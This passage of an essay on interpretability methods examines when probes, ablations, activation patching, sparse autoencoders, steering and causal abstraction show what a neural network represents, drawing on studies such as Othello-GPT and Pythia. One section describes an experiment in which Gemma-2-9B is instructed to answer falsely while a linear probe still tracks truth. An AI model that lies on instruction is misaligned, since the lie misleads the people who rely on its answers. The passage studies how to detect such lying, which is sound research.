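The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task. In these tests the input included the word BERT had to predict, which explains the high accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9 or 56.2, slightly more than random removal did. BERT therefore seems to use phrase boundaries a little at this layer when predicting a hidden word.

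The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. In the earlier example of a feature that is present when exactly one of two units is 1, a logistic probe does no better than chance, so the procedure would stop before removing anything. A later layer could still compute the feature from the two units and use it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) proposes more precise ways of removing linear information, but these would not remove this feature either.

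### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

Removing a feature can show that it matters, but replacing it with a different value tests a more specific prediction. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, replaced features in Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts legal next moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The training data did not include the rules or a picture of the board.

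After the network had trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent on normal test games, including ones with that opening.

A probe with one intermediate layer classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, against about 26 per cent on an untrained network. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues then chose one disc, for example a white one, and adjusted the network's activations step by step until the probe classified it as black. They made the change at a chosen layer and repeated it at every later one, because later layers also receive information from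 unedited states for earlier moves.

The network's predictions changed to suit the edited board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compares the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board for 1,000 test positions, counting as errors both illegal moves the network included and legal moves it left out. The average fell from 2.72 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

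The probe had an intermediate layer of its own, so the probe rather than the network might have computed the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions. Nanda and colleagues largely answered this objection by changing the categories. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. A linear probe then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the colours.

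The earlier failure of linear probes is another case of the two-unit problem. A disc is white when either it belongs to the player about to move or black is about to move, but not both. Even if the network encodes both facts linearly, a linear probe cannot combine them to find the colour. With the new categories, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the state at each layer, which reduced the average number of errors to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

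High probe accuracy alone would be weaker evidence of an internal board, since much of the board can be predicted from which squares each player has played on. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a summary of the moves that ignores every flip, and concludes that the evidence for an internal board is strongest for "mine" and "yours". The edits are better evidence than the probes because they show that the directions affect the network's moves as a board would.

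These interventions do not show that the network relies only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Perhaps a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. But editing the board in late positions still changed the moves as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network may use both the simpler rule and the board.

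### A network that counts

A researcher can also take a replacement state from another run of the same network, which avoids having to build one with a probe. This is activation patching:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second input, the target, but at a chosen layer replace some of the activations with those saved from the source.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and check whether the output has moved towards the answer for the source.

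Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer, which divides a picture into a grid and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each square. The network produces its answer from an extra token, called CLS, that belongs to no square. The network had 12 layers and counted one to ten black shapes with perfect accuracy on training and test pictures.

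In one pair of pictures, the first contained a small square and a rectangle, and the second contained only that square. Huang and Chang swapped activations between the network's runs on the two pictures. They also trained linear probes to predict the number of shapes from each kind of token.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe decode the count from an object's token? | Poorly | Weakly | Yes, above 90% |
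| Does patching the square's token change the answer? | No | Yes | No |
| Can a probe decode the count from the CLS token? | Poorly | Yes, above 90% | Yes, above 90% |
| Does patching the CLS token change the answer? | No | No | Yes |

The middle column is surprising because the square is the same in both pictures. Patching its token from the two-shape picture into the one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, so by then the token must have contained something about the rest of the scene. When the source had three shapes and the target had only one of them, patching that shape's token raised the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3, so the token did not simply contain the count. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures.

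The final layers are less surprising. Since the answer comes from the CLS token, an object's token can affect it only if a later layer passes information from the object's token to the CLS token. After the last layer that does this, the object's token cannot affect the answer, whatever a probe can decode from it. Its state is responsive and has a usable format but has no causal efficacy, at least for the count.

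Patching the count in the CLS token has no effect in the middle layers, perhaps because later layers keep adding information from the objects' tokens, which still reflect the original picture. Huang and Chang suggest something similar but call their account preliminary. If so, later layers revise the count in the CLS token, and the experiment does not show that the count is unused.

### Sparse autoencoders and a truth probe

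A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, and a probe finds only the feature a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to avoid both problems by learning its own list of features. It turns a state h into a longer list of numbers a, and then rebuilds the state from that list:

a = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂a + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers set by training, and σ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close as possible to h while keeping most entries of a at zero. Each entry aᵢ measures how active one feature is, and the matching column dᵢ of W₂ is that feature's direction. To ablate a feature, a researcher subtracts aᵢdᵢ from h.

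Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used these features to analyse a truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, to answer falsely when judging whether factual statements were true. A linear probe could still tell true statements from false ones: given one of each, it scored the true one higher about 98 per cent of the time.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features at one layer by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and again by how much a small change in the feature would alter the balance between the answers "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer than one.

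Removing 54 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The 27 per cent comes from one of the more favourable settings. Across five repetitions with 23 shared features, the averages for shared, probe-only and random features were 10.5, 5.9 and 1.0 per cent. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2, 8.5 and 1.0 per cent. The order stayed the same, but the gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller.

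A comparison of sets of 16 features helps explain the mismatch.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's output, allowing for how active they are | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Greatest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4 | 0.06 |
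| At random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The most effective set of features came from the probe, once the selection accounted for how active each feature was. Removing the probe's entire direction also flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. The model therefore uses the direction that the probe found, and the paper's title overstates its evidence. The results instead contradict the assumption that the features with the largest weights in a probe are the ones that affect the model's answers.

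The flips also did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True", which differs somewhat from recording that a statement is true.

### A network that solves puzzles

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found a sharper mismatch in a network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising two internal states. It updates its low-level state several times for each update of its high-level state. On difficult Sudoku puzzles, linear probes detected with about 88 per cent accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. But removing the probes' directions affected the solutions no more than removing random directions.

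The high-level state as a whole clearly mattered, since ablating it at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points. Rodrigues and Kang then tried removing features found with sparse autoencoders. Removing the 50 most active features lowered the share by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. In a version of the network trained with a different method, both removals lowered it by about 29.6 points. They conclude that the computation is spread across the state and does not depend on a few important features.

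That may be right, but the results could have two other explanations. Removing the one direction a probe uses can leave the same information decodable along others, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal until no probe succeeded. A feature can also be very active for every puzzle without distinguishing one solution from another, so its activity doesn't reliably show how important it is.

The maze experiments show that ablation and patching can also disagree. Ablating the high-level state at every step lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 points, while ablating the low-level state lowered it by 8.5. Patching in a state from a different maze reversed this ranking for most of the process. From the fourth step on, patching the low-level state lowered the share by 43 to 56 points, while patching the high-level state made little difference until the end.

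These results are compatible because ablation tests whether the network can manage without a state, whereas patching also tests what happens when the state is wrong, and a wrong state can do more harm than a missing one. The large effect of the borrowed state suggests that the low-level state carries details of the particular maze, even though the network can often find a path without it. Probes would not have revealed this difference, because path validity was easy to decode from both states.

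### Features that respond and features that steer

Steering means adding to a state rather than removing or replacing part of it. A researcher chooses a direction v, adds a multiple of it while the model generates text, and compares the result with ordinary text and with text produced by adding a random direction:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can instead raise the activity of one feature and rebuild the state.

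People usually label such a feature by the text that activates it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show that this text can be a poor guide to what the feature does. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens (words or word fragments) that its direction most favours when converted directly into a prediction. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its *output score* measures how much more likely a token from the list becomes when the researcher amplifies the feature after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

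In the smaller of two Gemma-2 models, a feature in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score near zero. Another feature, in layer 22, had an input score of zero for "hair" and an output score of 0.81. Moderately amplifying the layer 22 feature made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. Few features scored highly on both.

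The distinction resembles the one between responsiveness and causal efficacy, but imperfectly, because a feature with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. When the "primary" feature was amplified enough, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". Similarly, a feature in layer 18 that responded to "contact" produced "lenses". These effects make sense for a state that records which word has just occurred. The output score misses much of this because it measures how much a feature promotes its own word, not the words that would naturally follow it.

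For steering, the output score is still useful. Without selection, a text of up to 20 tokens contained on average about half a token from the feature's list. Keeping only features with output scores above 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4. On AxBench, a standard test of steering, Arad and colleagues report scores two to three times those in earlier work. Part of that gain did not come from selection, because their unselected features also scored higher than the earlier ones. Selection raised the score from 0.29 for unselected features to 0.55 at one layer, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds that the features that correlate best with a behaviour are not always the best for steering it.

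The same direction-finding method can work in one model and fail in another. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the next event in a story would change the relationship between characters. In OLMo, an openly available model, adding the probe's direction raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Stronger steering had larger effects but made some stories repetitive or incoherent. Gemma's probes were more accurate overall, but in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, adding and subtracting the direction both lowered the share at higher strengths and often ruined the text.

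Successful steering does not show what the model does when nobody intervenes. A strong intervention can push the network into a state it would never reach by itself, much as a large current in MT disrupts the area instead of favouring one direction of motion. Ablation is better evidence of ordinary use because it removes only what the network itself produced.

### Stitching networks together

The similarity measures discussed earlier compare two networks' responses, but not how the networks use them. Almudévar and Ortega also used model stitching, which passes one network's state through a trained map into the later layers of another to test whether those layers can use it. Both networks stay frozen while the map is trained. If the combined network performs about as well as the second network did alone, the first network's state contains what those later layers need, in a form the map can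 convert.

Suppose network A has a state of two units, each 0 or 1, and its later layers can compute whether exactly one of them is 1. Network B has the same two units plus a third that is 1 only when both of the others are, and its later layers take only a weighted sum. A map from B's state to A's can drop the third unit, and A's later layers then get every case right. A linear map from A's state to B's cannot produce the third unit, so the combined network gets at most three of the four cases right. A more powerful map could compute the missing unit, but it would then be doing computation that B is supposed to do, just as an overly powerful probe can do computation that the language model is supposed to do.

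Stitching therefore tests whether one network *can* use another's state, which a similarity score does not show. But success does not show that the first network uses that state itself. In the counting network, for example, a simple map could probably pass the count from an object's token at the last layer to a second network that needed it, even though the original network does not use the count there.

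A related method swaps the directions used to intervene instead of the layers. *MetaOthello* (2026) studies networks that learn more than one variant of Othello. Directions from a probe trained on the classic game edited the board in another variant about as accurately as that variant's own directions did, although the two sets were only moderately similar. The network's later layers evidently respond to both sets in much the same way, which comparing the directions alone would not have shown.

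### What a null result shows

If removing a feature changes nothing, the network may not use it, or it may have a second copy. Suppose two units are each 1 when a predator is near, and a simulated animal flees if their sum is at least 1. Setting either unit to zero makes no difference, but the animal never flees if both are zero. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The backup in this network works immediately, whereas other areas of a brain may take time to compensate for a silenced one.

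Such copies are likely in many language models because each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers can also read. This is partly why Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's board at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) points out that editing one layer did have some effect. But fully controlling a state that several layers build and use may require changing it at more than one layer.

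Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models that handle both text and pictures. They looked for a direction that separates the average state for text from the average state for pictures. In a model called Emu3, removing this direction from either an early or a late group of layers hurt almost the same tasks to a similar degree. They take this as a sign of redundant copies. The copies cannot be complete backups for each other, though, because removing either one did harm.

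An intervention can also fail because it targets the wrong direction. In Chameleon-7B, another of these models, removing the direction between text and pictures lowered accuracy on a written navigation task by 27.6 percentage points and slightly improved accuracy on a logic task. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The same approach seemed to fail in the larger Chameleon-30B, where it had no effect in any of 19 combinations of layers and strengths. Zhang and colleagues had estimated that direction without showing the model real pictures. When they estimated it again with real pictures, the new direction was noticeably different, and removing it from the middle layers harmed accuracy on the navigation task by 33.2 points more than on the logic task.

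One can always object that a network might use another copy of the information or another direction, so that possibility alone is not enough to dismiss a null result. In BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating pictures, a probe on the understanding route reached 73 per cent accuracy with a single direction. Removing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than others, and neither did removing up to 32 directions at once. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial information there is mixed with information the model needs for other tasks. Their results support this conclusion better than a single failed ablation would, but only for the kinds of directions they tried.

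A null result is also more convincing when the same method has an effect elsewhere in the same network. Elazar and colleagues' procedure left word prediction intact after removing phrase boundaries but severely damaged it after removing parts of speech. Like the extra eye-movement task in the experiments on LIP, the second result shows that the intervention was strong enough to reveal a dependence of that kind. For the puzzle solver, ablating the whole state shows that the network needs it, but no ablation of a decoded feature had a specific effect, so it is unclear whether the method could detect one.

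## Why a causal effect does not by itself fix what is represented

Suppose a person reaches for a cup and misses. A stroke may have weakened the arm, or electrical stimulation of the visual system may have made the cup appear ten centimetres to the left of where it is. In both cases the state of some brain tissue affected the reach, but only in the second did it do so because of what it represented. The reach would have succeeded if the cup had been where the person saw it.

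The two explanations also predict different behaviour in other tasks. Someone who sees the cup too far to the left should miss in that direction with either hand, and should point to the wrong place when asked where the cup is. Someone with one weak arm should miss other things with that arm too, but should point to the cup accurately with the other hand.

Baker and colleagues argue that showing a state has some effect is not enough to settle its content. To show that it has a particular content, a researcher has to find the pattern of effects one would expect if it had that content. The content of the frog's signal remains unsettled even though its effect on behaviour is established.

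Researchers could also locate a state in a language model, measure when it is active and change the model's behaviour by altering it, without being able to say what it represents. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Xeno-Interpretability* and suspect that some of these states match no human concept. They show mathematically that there are more ways to divide up a network's possible states than finite descriptions can name, but accept that this doesn't show that any model uses a division that nobody can name.

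### Harding's three tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns conditions on representation that many philosophers accept into experiments on language models. A model's activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, only if they carry information about it, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property.

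The test for information is a probe that predicts the property well enough on sentences outside its training data.

To test whether a model uses a property, the researcher changes the activations so that probes predict the property with less certainty, and checks whether the model's output gets worse. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children", and a probe assigns a 99 per cent probability to the subject being singular. The probe's uncertainty is about 0.08 bits. If the intervention lowers that probability to 50 per cent, the uncertainty rises to one bit.

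Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible probe for the property less certain. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, an intervention meant to remove information about grammatical number might also disrupt information about the sentence's structure, and the researcher would wrongly attribute the resulting errors to the loss of number information.

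The output must also get worse in a way that losing information about the property would explain. Suppose the model gives 99 per cent probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". Losing information about grammatical number should bring the two probabilities closer together. If the model instead then gave 99 per cent to "was", its answer might also be worse, but the loss of information about number would not explain the change.

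To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT has judged "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. It may have done so because an internal state misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher adjusts that state until the probes for part of speech move towards "noun", again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

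A researcher can also run this test in reverse by making the model err in a predicted way. In the sentence about the man with the children, moving the probes from "singular" to "plural" should make the model prefer "are". Random damage could also produce a wrong answer, but is unlikely to produce this particular mistake in sentence after sentence. The edits to Othello-GPT's board were such a test, because they led the network to predict moves for the wrong board.

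Some other experiments on networks meet Harding's standards less well. When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical relations from BERT, they almost certainly changed other properties too. Tiwari and colleagues' ablations mostly changed answers from "True" to "False", but if they had only removed information about which statements were true, answers should have changed in both directions.

Harding describes an ideal that experiments can only approximate, because nobody can train a probe for every other property. A researcher can train several probes for each property that seems relevant, and compare the intervention with random changes of the same size. If two properties nearly always occur together, Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. Which probes count as plausible is also an open problem, though Harding suggests that they should usually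 be linear and no larger than necessary.

### Swapping the parts of an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends this kind of test from one property to a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for explaining networks, and as a way to avoid "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with what happens inside them. The test has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm with named intermediate variables.
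2. Map each variable to part of the network's internal state.
3. Use activation patching to swap the part of the state that corresponds to one variable from one input, called the source, into the network's run on another, called the base.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

The swap is called an interchange intervention. The share of swaps for which the two answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

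Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The base input is 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6, and the source input is 4, 6 and 9, which sum to 19. In the base run, the researcher replaces the state that is supposed to hold S with the same state from the source run. The network's answer should then depend on what that state contributes to the final sum.

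| What the swapped state contributes | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| a | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| b | 1 + 6 + 3 = 10 |
| a + b | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| b + c | 1 + 15 = 16 |
| The whole sum | 19 |

Ablating the state would have shown only that the answer got worse. An answer of 13, together with matching results for many other pairs of inputs, is much more specific evidence that the state passes on a + b.

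Even then, the network may not have added a and b yet. The result would also be 13 if the layer kept them on two separate units for a later layer to add. To distinguish these cases, the researcher could compare inputs with the same a + b, such as 4 + 6 + 9 and 3 + 7 + 9. If the state keeps only the sum of a and b, it should be the same for both inputs.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs match, meaning that both contain identical objects or both contain different ones. A natural algorithm first decides whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results. If the second pair is two smiling faces and a researcher sets the variable for that pair to "different", the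 algorithm gives the wrong answer. That variable therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria.

In networks trained on this task, earlier work by Geiger and others found no separate groups of units that corresponded to the variables. It did find them after rotating the space of activations, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of the original units. In general, a researcher uses an *alignment map*, φ, to convert the state h into new coordinates. If one set of coordinates holds S and the rest hold everything else, C, the altered state is

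h′ = φ⁻¹(S from the source, C from the base)

where φ⁻¹ converts the coordinates back into activations. In a method called distributed alignment search, the researcher trains φ to make the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A powerful probe can do a network's computation for it, and so can a powerful alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different states at every layer. They also assume that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right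 order.

The first two assumptions mean that the state identifies the input, so an unrestricted map can recover the input from the state, run the algorithm itself, and write the algorithm's variables into the new coordinates. A swap may produce a combination of coordinates that never occurs in an ordinary run, and the map can convert that combination into any state that makes the network give the required answer. With such a map, one could find b + c in the network that adds three numbers as easily as a + b, regardless of what the network actually did.

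Sutter and colleagues also tested maps that researchers can train in practice. In a small network trained on the task with two pairs, they could find the variables easily with linear maps in the early layers, but had much less success in the third. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network kept the variables. The most complex maps reached more than 80 per cent accuracy even when the network's weights were random.

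The results for language models were starker. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical text introduced Juana and Kristi, then described Kristi giving something to someone and ended just before naming the recipient. The model had to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named.

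Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet untrained models of every size matched the algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy when the maps were non-linear. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map was almost perfectly accurate from the start. A linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

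An untrained model can't do the task, so it can't be using the algorithm to do it. A perfect score with a powerful map is therefore no evidence that a trained model uses the algorithm either.

The causal test needs a limit on the map, and any such limit is an assumption about format. A researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the network encodes its variables along directions, much as a measure of usable information depends on the chosen class of decoders. A researcher can claim that a state has a causal effect without assuming a format, but claiming that it has this effect *because it carries a + b* requires deciding what counts as carrying a + b. Causal efficacy is therefore not fully independent of the transformation criterion.

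Allowing only linear maps could miss variables that a network uses. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. In these networks, the direction of an activation pattern encoded the symbol, and the size of the pattern encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. In 2025 they knew of no large language model, trained in the usual way, that encoded a causal variable non-linearly. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point for such models, though failing to find a variable with them does not show that it is absent.

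*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations through causal abstraction, but its definition allows only linear maps that never make a pattern of activations larger. It also notes that more than one map may match the same network to the same algorithm.

### When linear maps mislead

In a dispute that began in 2023, Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a single direction in a network's activations can produce an "interpretability illusion". Such a direction can combine two parts. One part varies with the feature of interest but has no effect on the output. The other is normally inactive but would affect the output if activated. Patching along this direction uses the variation in the first part to activate the second, so the output changes as though the network used the feature.

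Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses a part that does not affect the output. Atticus Geiger, first author of the 2025 paper on computational explanation, was an author on both sides of the exchange.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in which both parts are active in ordinary use. They imagine adding one unit to a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. The unit records whether the subject is masculine or feminine and has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear map can tie this unit to the direction that controls the verb. Swapping a state from "the woman" into "the man" can then change the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

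The addition example shows how completely a linear map can succeed in such a case. Suppose one layer has two units, u = a + b and v = a + b + c, and the output simply copies v. Nothing reads u. The linear map

φ(u, v) = (u, v − u)

gives S = a + b and C = c. For the base input, 1 + 2 + 3, the units are 3 and 6, so S and C are both 3. The source, 4 + 6 + 9, has S = 10. After the swap, S is 10 and C is 3, which converts back to u = 10 and v = 13. The output is 13, exactly as the algorithm predicts, and the same thing happens for every pair of inputs.

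Wu and colleagues' reply is somewhat persuasive here, because 10 and 13 are the values the network would itself produce for 4 + 6 + 3, so the intervention has not forced it into an unnatural state. But the later layers only copy a finished sum, so it is false that they take a + b from this layer and add c to it.

If the researcher holds u constant, the network's ordinary answers stay the same, but the swap no longer has any effect. The evidence for S therefore depended on a unit that the network never uses.

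Sutter and colleagues found such features in real language models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Their experiments tested grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They conclude that high accuracy under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to reflect what the model does. They also admit that it is hard to define when two directions in a deep network work independently, so there may be no sharp distinction between spurious and genuine features.

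The location of a variable is uncertain for a similar reason. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under all corresponding interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is represented.

### Explanations that predict new cases

Geiger and colleagues replied to the 2025 theorem. They see it as a stronger version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that if computation is defined loosely enough, physical objects carry out computations that nobody would seriously attribute to them.

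They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map would let a researcher control the network perfectly in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what will happen in new cases.

Suppose a child learns the task with shapes and faces. If the child has a general way of recognising sameness and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, the child should also succeed with arrows. If the child fails, the internal state may represent sameness only for a limited range of objects. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that variables found with linear maps help predict how language models handle new versions of a task. In one case, a model had to say whether a price lay between two others, and the new versions used different currencies.

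Sutter and colleagues had found something similar. When they trained a non-linear map on texts with one set of names and tested it on texts with another, its accuracy was low.

This gives researchers a reason beyond convenience to limit the map, but it leaves open how far a map has to generalise. The non-linear maps worked on texts outside their training data, provided the names were familiar. Someone interested only in those names could say that the maps generalised far enough.

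Misrepresentation raises a further difficulty. Suppose a network follows the algorithm for sameness except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. It seems to misrepresent that pair. But the network would perfectly match another algorithm that includes the exception in its rule, and judged against that algorithm, it has made no mistake. This is a version of the disjunction problem, which also arises for accounts that define representation by correlation.

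Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the algorithm without the exception. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may be better at predicting new cases. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats its answer as an error and tends to correct it. Either could be a good reason, but neither comes from the swaps, which favour the algorithm with the exception.

### What counts as a world model

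Many researchers say a network has a "world model" when its states seem to represent the situation that produced its input. The July 2025 paper *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* tries to make this precise. In its main example, a robot vacuum cleaner receives pictures of a living room, and the proposed world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this model if a simple map, such as a linear one, converts its internal state into the position. The position must also be a simple function of the real room, or at least one that people can describe.

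The definition requires more than good performance. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored list of moves, but calling that list a model of the game would be unhelpful. Further conditions exclude cases where a simple map exists for uninteresting reasons.

| Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| The map from the state must be simple | A map that works out the world model itself |
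| No equally simple map works on the input ("learned") | A model that was already in the data |
| No equally simple map works on the output ("emergent") | A model that the task itself asks for |
| The model predicts some aspect of the output ("causal") | A model that later layers ignore |

The second condition excludes more than one might expect. Word co-occurrence counts already contain rough linear information about gender and about which city is the capital of which country, so finding that information in a language model's states doesn't show that the model's processing produced it. The paper also suggests comparing the network with a random function of the same input. The untrained Pythia models provide such a comparison, and the non-linear maps fail it because they work just as well on those models as on trained ones.

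The paper illustrates the causal condition with a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit does not determine each character, so the definition allows a world model to account for only one aspect of the output. It also allows a model to apply only in some contexts, which, according to the paper, may be the most anyone can expect to find in a general-purpose system.

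These conditions are effective at excluding maps that perform too much of the computation. They also exclude the network with units a + b and a + b + c, because a linear map can compute a + b directly from the input.

But suppose the first unit holds a × b, the second holds a × b + c, and the output again copies the second. No linear map can recover the product from the input, or both the product and c from the output. A linear map can recover both from the two units, and the product and c together determine the output. The network therefore meets all four conditions for a model containing a × b and c, even though its later layers never use the unit that holds a × b. To discover this, a researcher would have to change that unit on its own and see that the output stayed the same.

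## Surveys of how researchers use the word representation

The conditions for a world model are a proposal about how researchers should use a term. Two surveys and one informal poll have instead examined whether scientists already share a meaning for "representation". In one survey, neuroscientists were asked to define the word, and in the other, scientists and philosophers were asked to apply it to made-up experiments.

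### Asking for definitions

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, surveyed neuroscientists who had published between 2010 and 2015 on place cells or on multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA), in which researchers train decoders on patterns of activity in brain scans. Vilarroya kept only papers that used "represent" in the sense of standing for something in the world, and emailed their corresponding authors, 134 for place cells and 132 for MVPA. Vilarroya asked them for an intuitive definition of representation, and whether one can measure it and, if so, with what measure and in what unit, such as a cell, a local population or a network. Of the 266 authors, 102 (38 per cent) answered, 14 declined and 150 did not reply.

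Probably no two respondents gave the same definition, but all except one thought that a representation needs both a neural and an environmental component. Some described the environmental component as the outside world, and others as a stimulus or its features. A third group mentioned behaviour or the animal's state, which could include hunger or pain and so is not clearly environmental. Vilarroya thinks most of them would accept a minimal definition of a representation as a pattern of neural activity that stands for some feature of the environment in the workings of the brain. However, Vilarroya had selected papers that already used the word in roughly that way, which makes the agreement less impressive.

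The respondents differed over what "standing for" involves. Some used neutral verbs such as "point" or "designate". Others said that neural activity carries information about the environment. In research on place cells, "information" usually means a statistical dependence of the kind mutual information measures, while in MVPA research it usually means what the activity is about, such as a rabbit or a banana. A third group wrote of "encoding", which suggests a formal correspondence between parts of the neural pattern and the feature. The rest used words like "map", "model" or "mirror", which suggest the kind of resemblance that Ramsey and Shea discuss. Vilarroya warns against reading a whole theory into a verb and thinks the four approaches may be compatible.

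Respondents generally accepted any measure of correlation or information, and nearly all were willing to find representations at any scale, from single cells to the whole brain. In practice, this amounts to the criterion of responsiveness. Some respondents wanted more, however. One said the activity should let the subject re-experience a stimulus that is no longer there. Another said some so-called representations would turn out to be "merely epiphenomenal", informative to the experimenter but not directly connected to how the brain operates. This second view comes close to requiring causal efficacy. Vilarroya includes remarks like these in a longer list of conditions, but the list also draws on the research literature, so the survey does not establish how many neuroscientists would insist on them.

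### Asking people to apply the word

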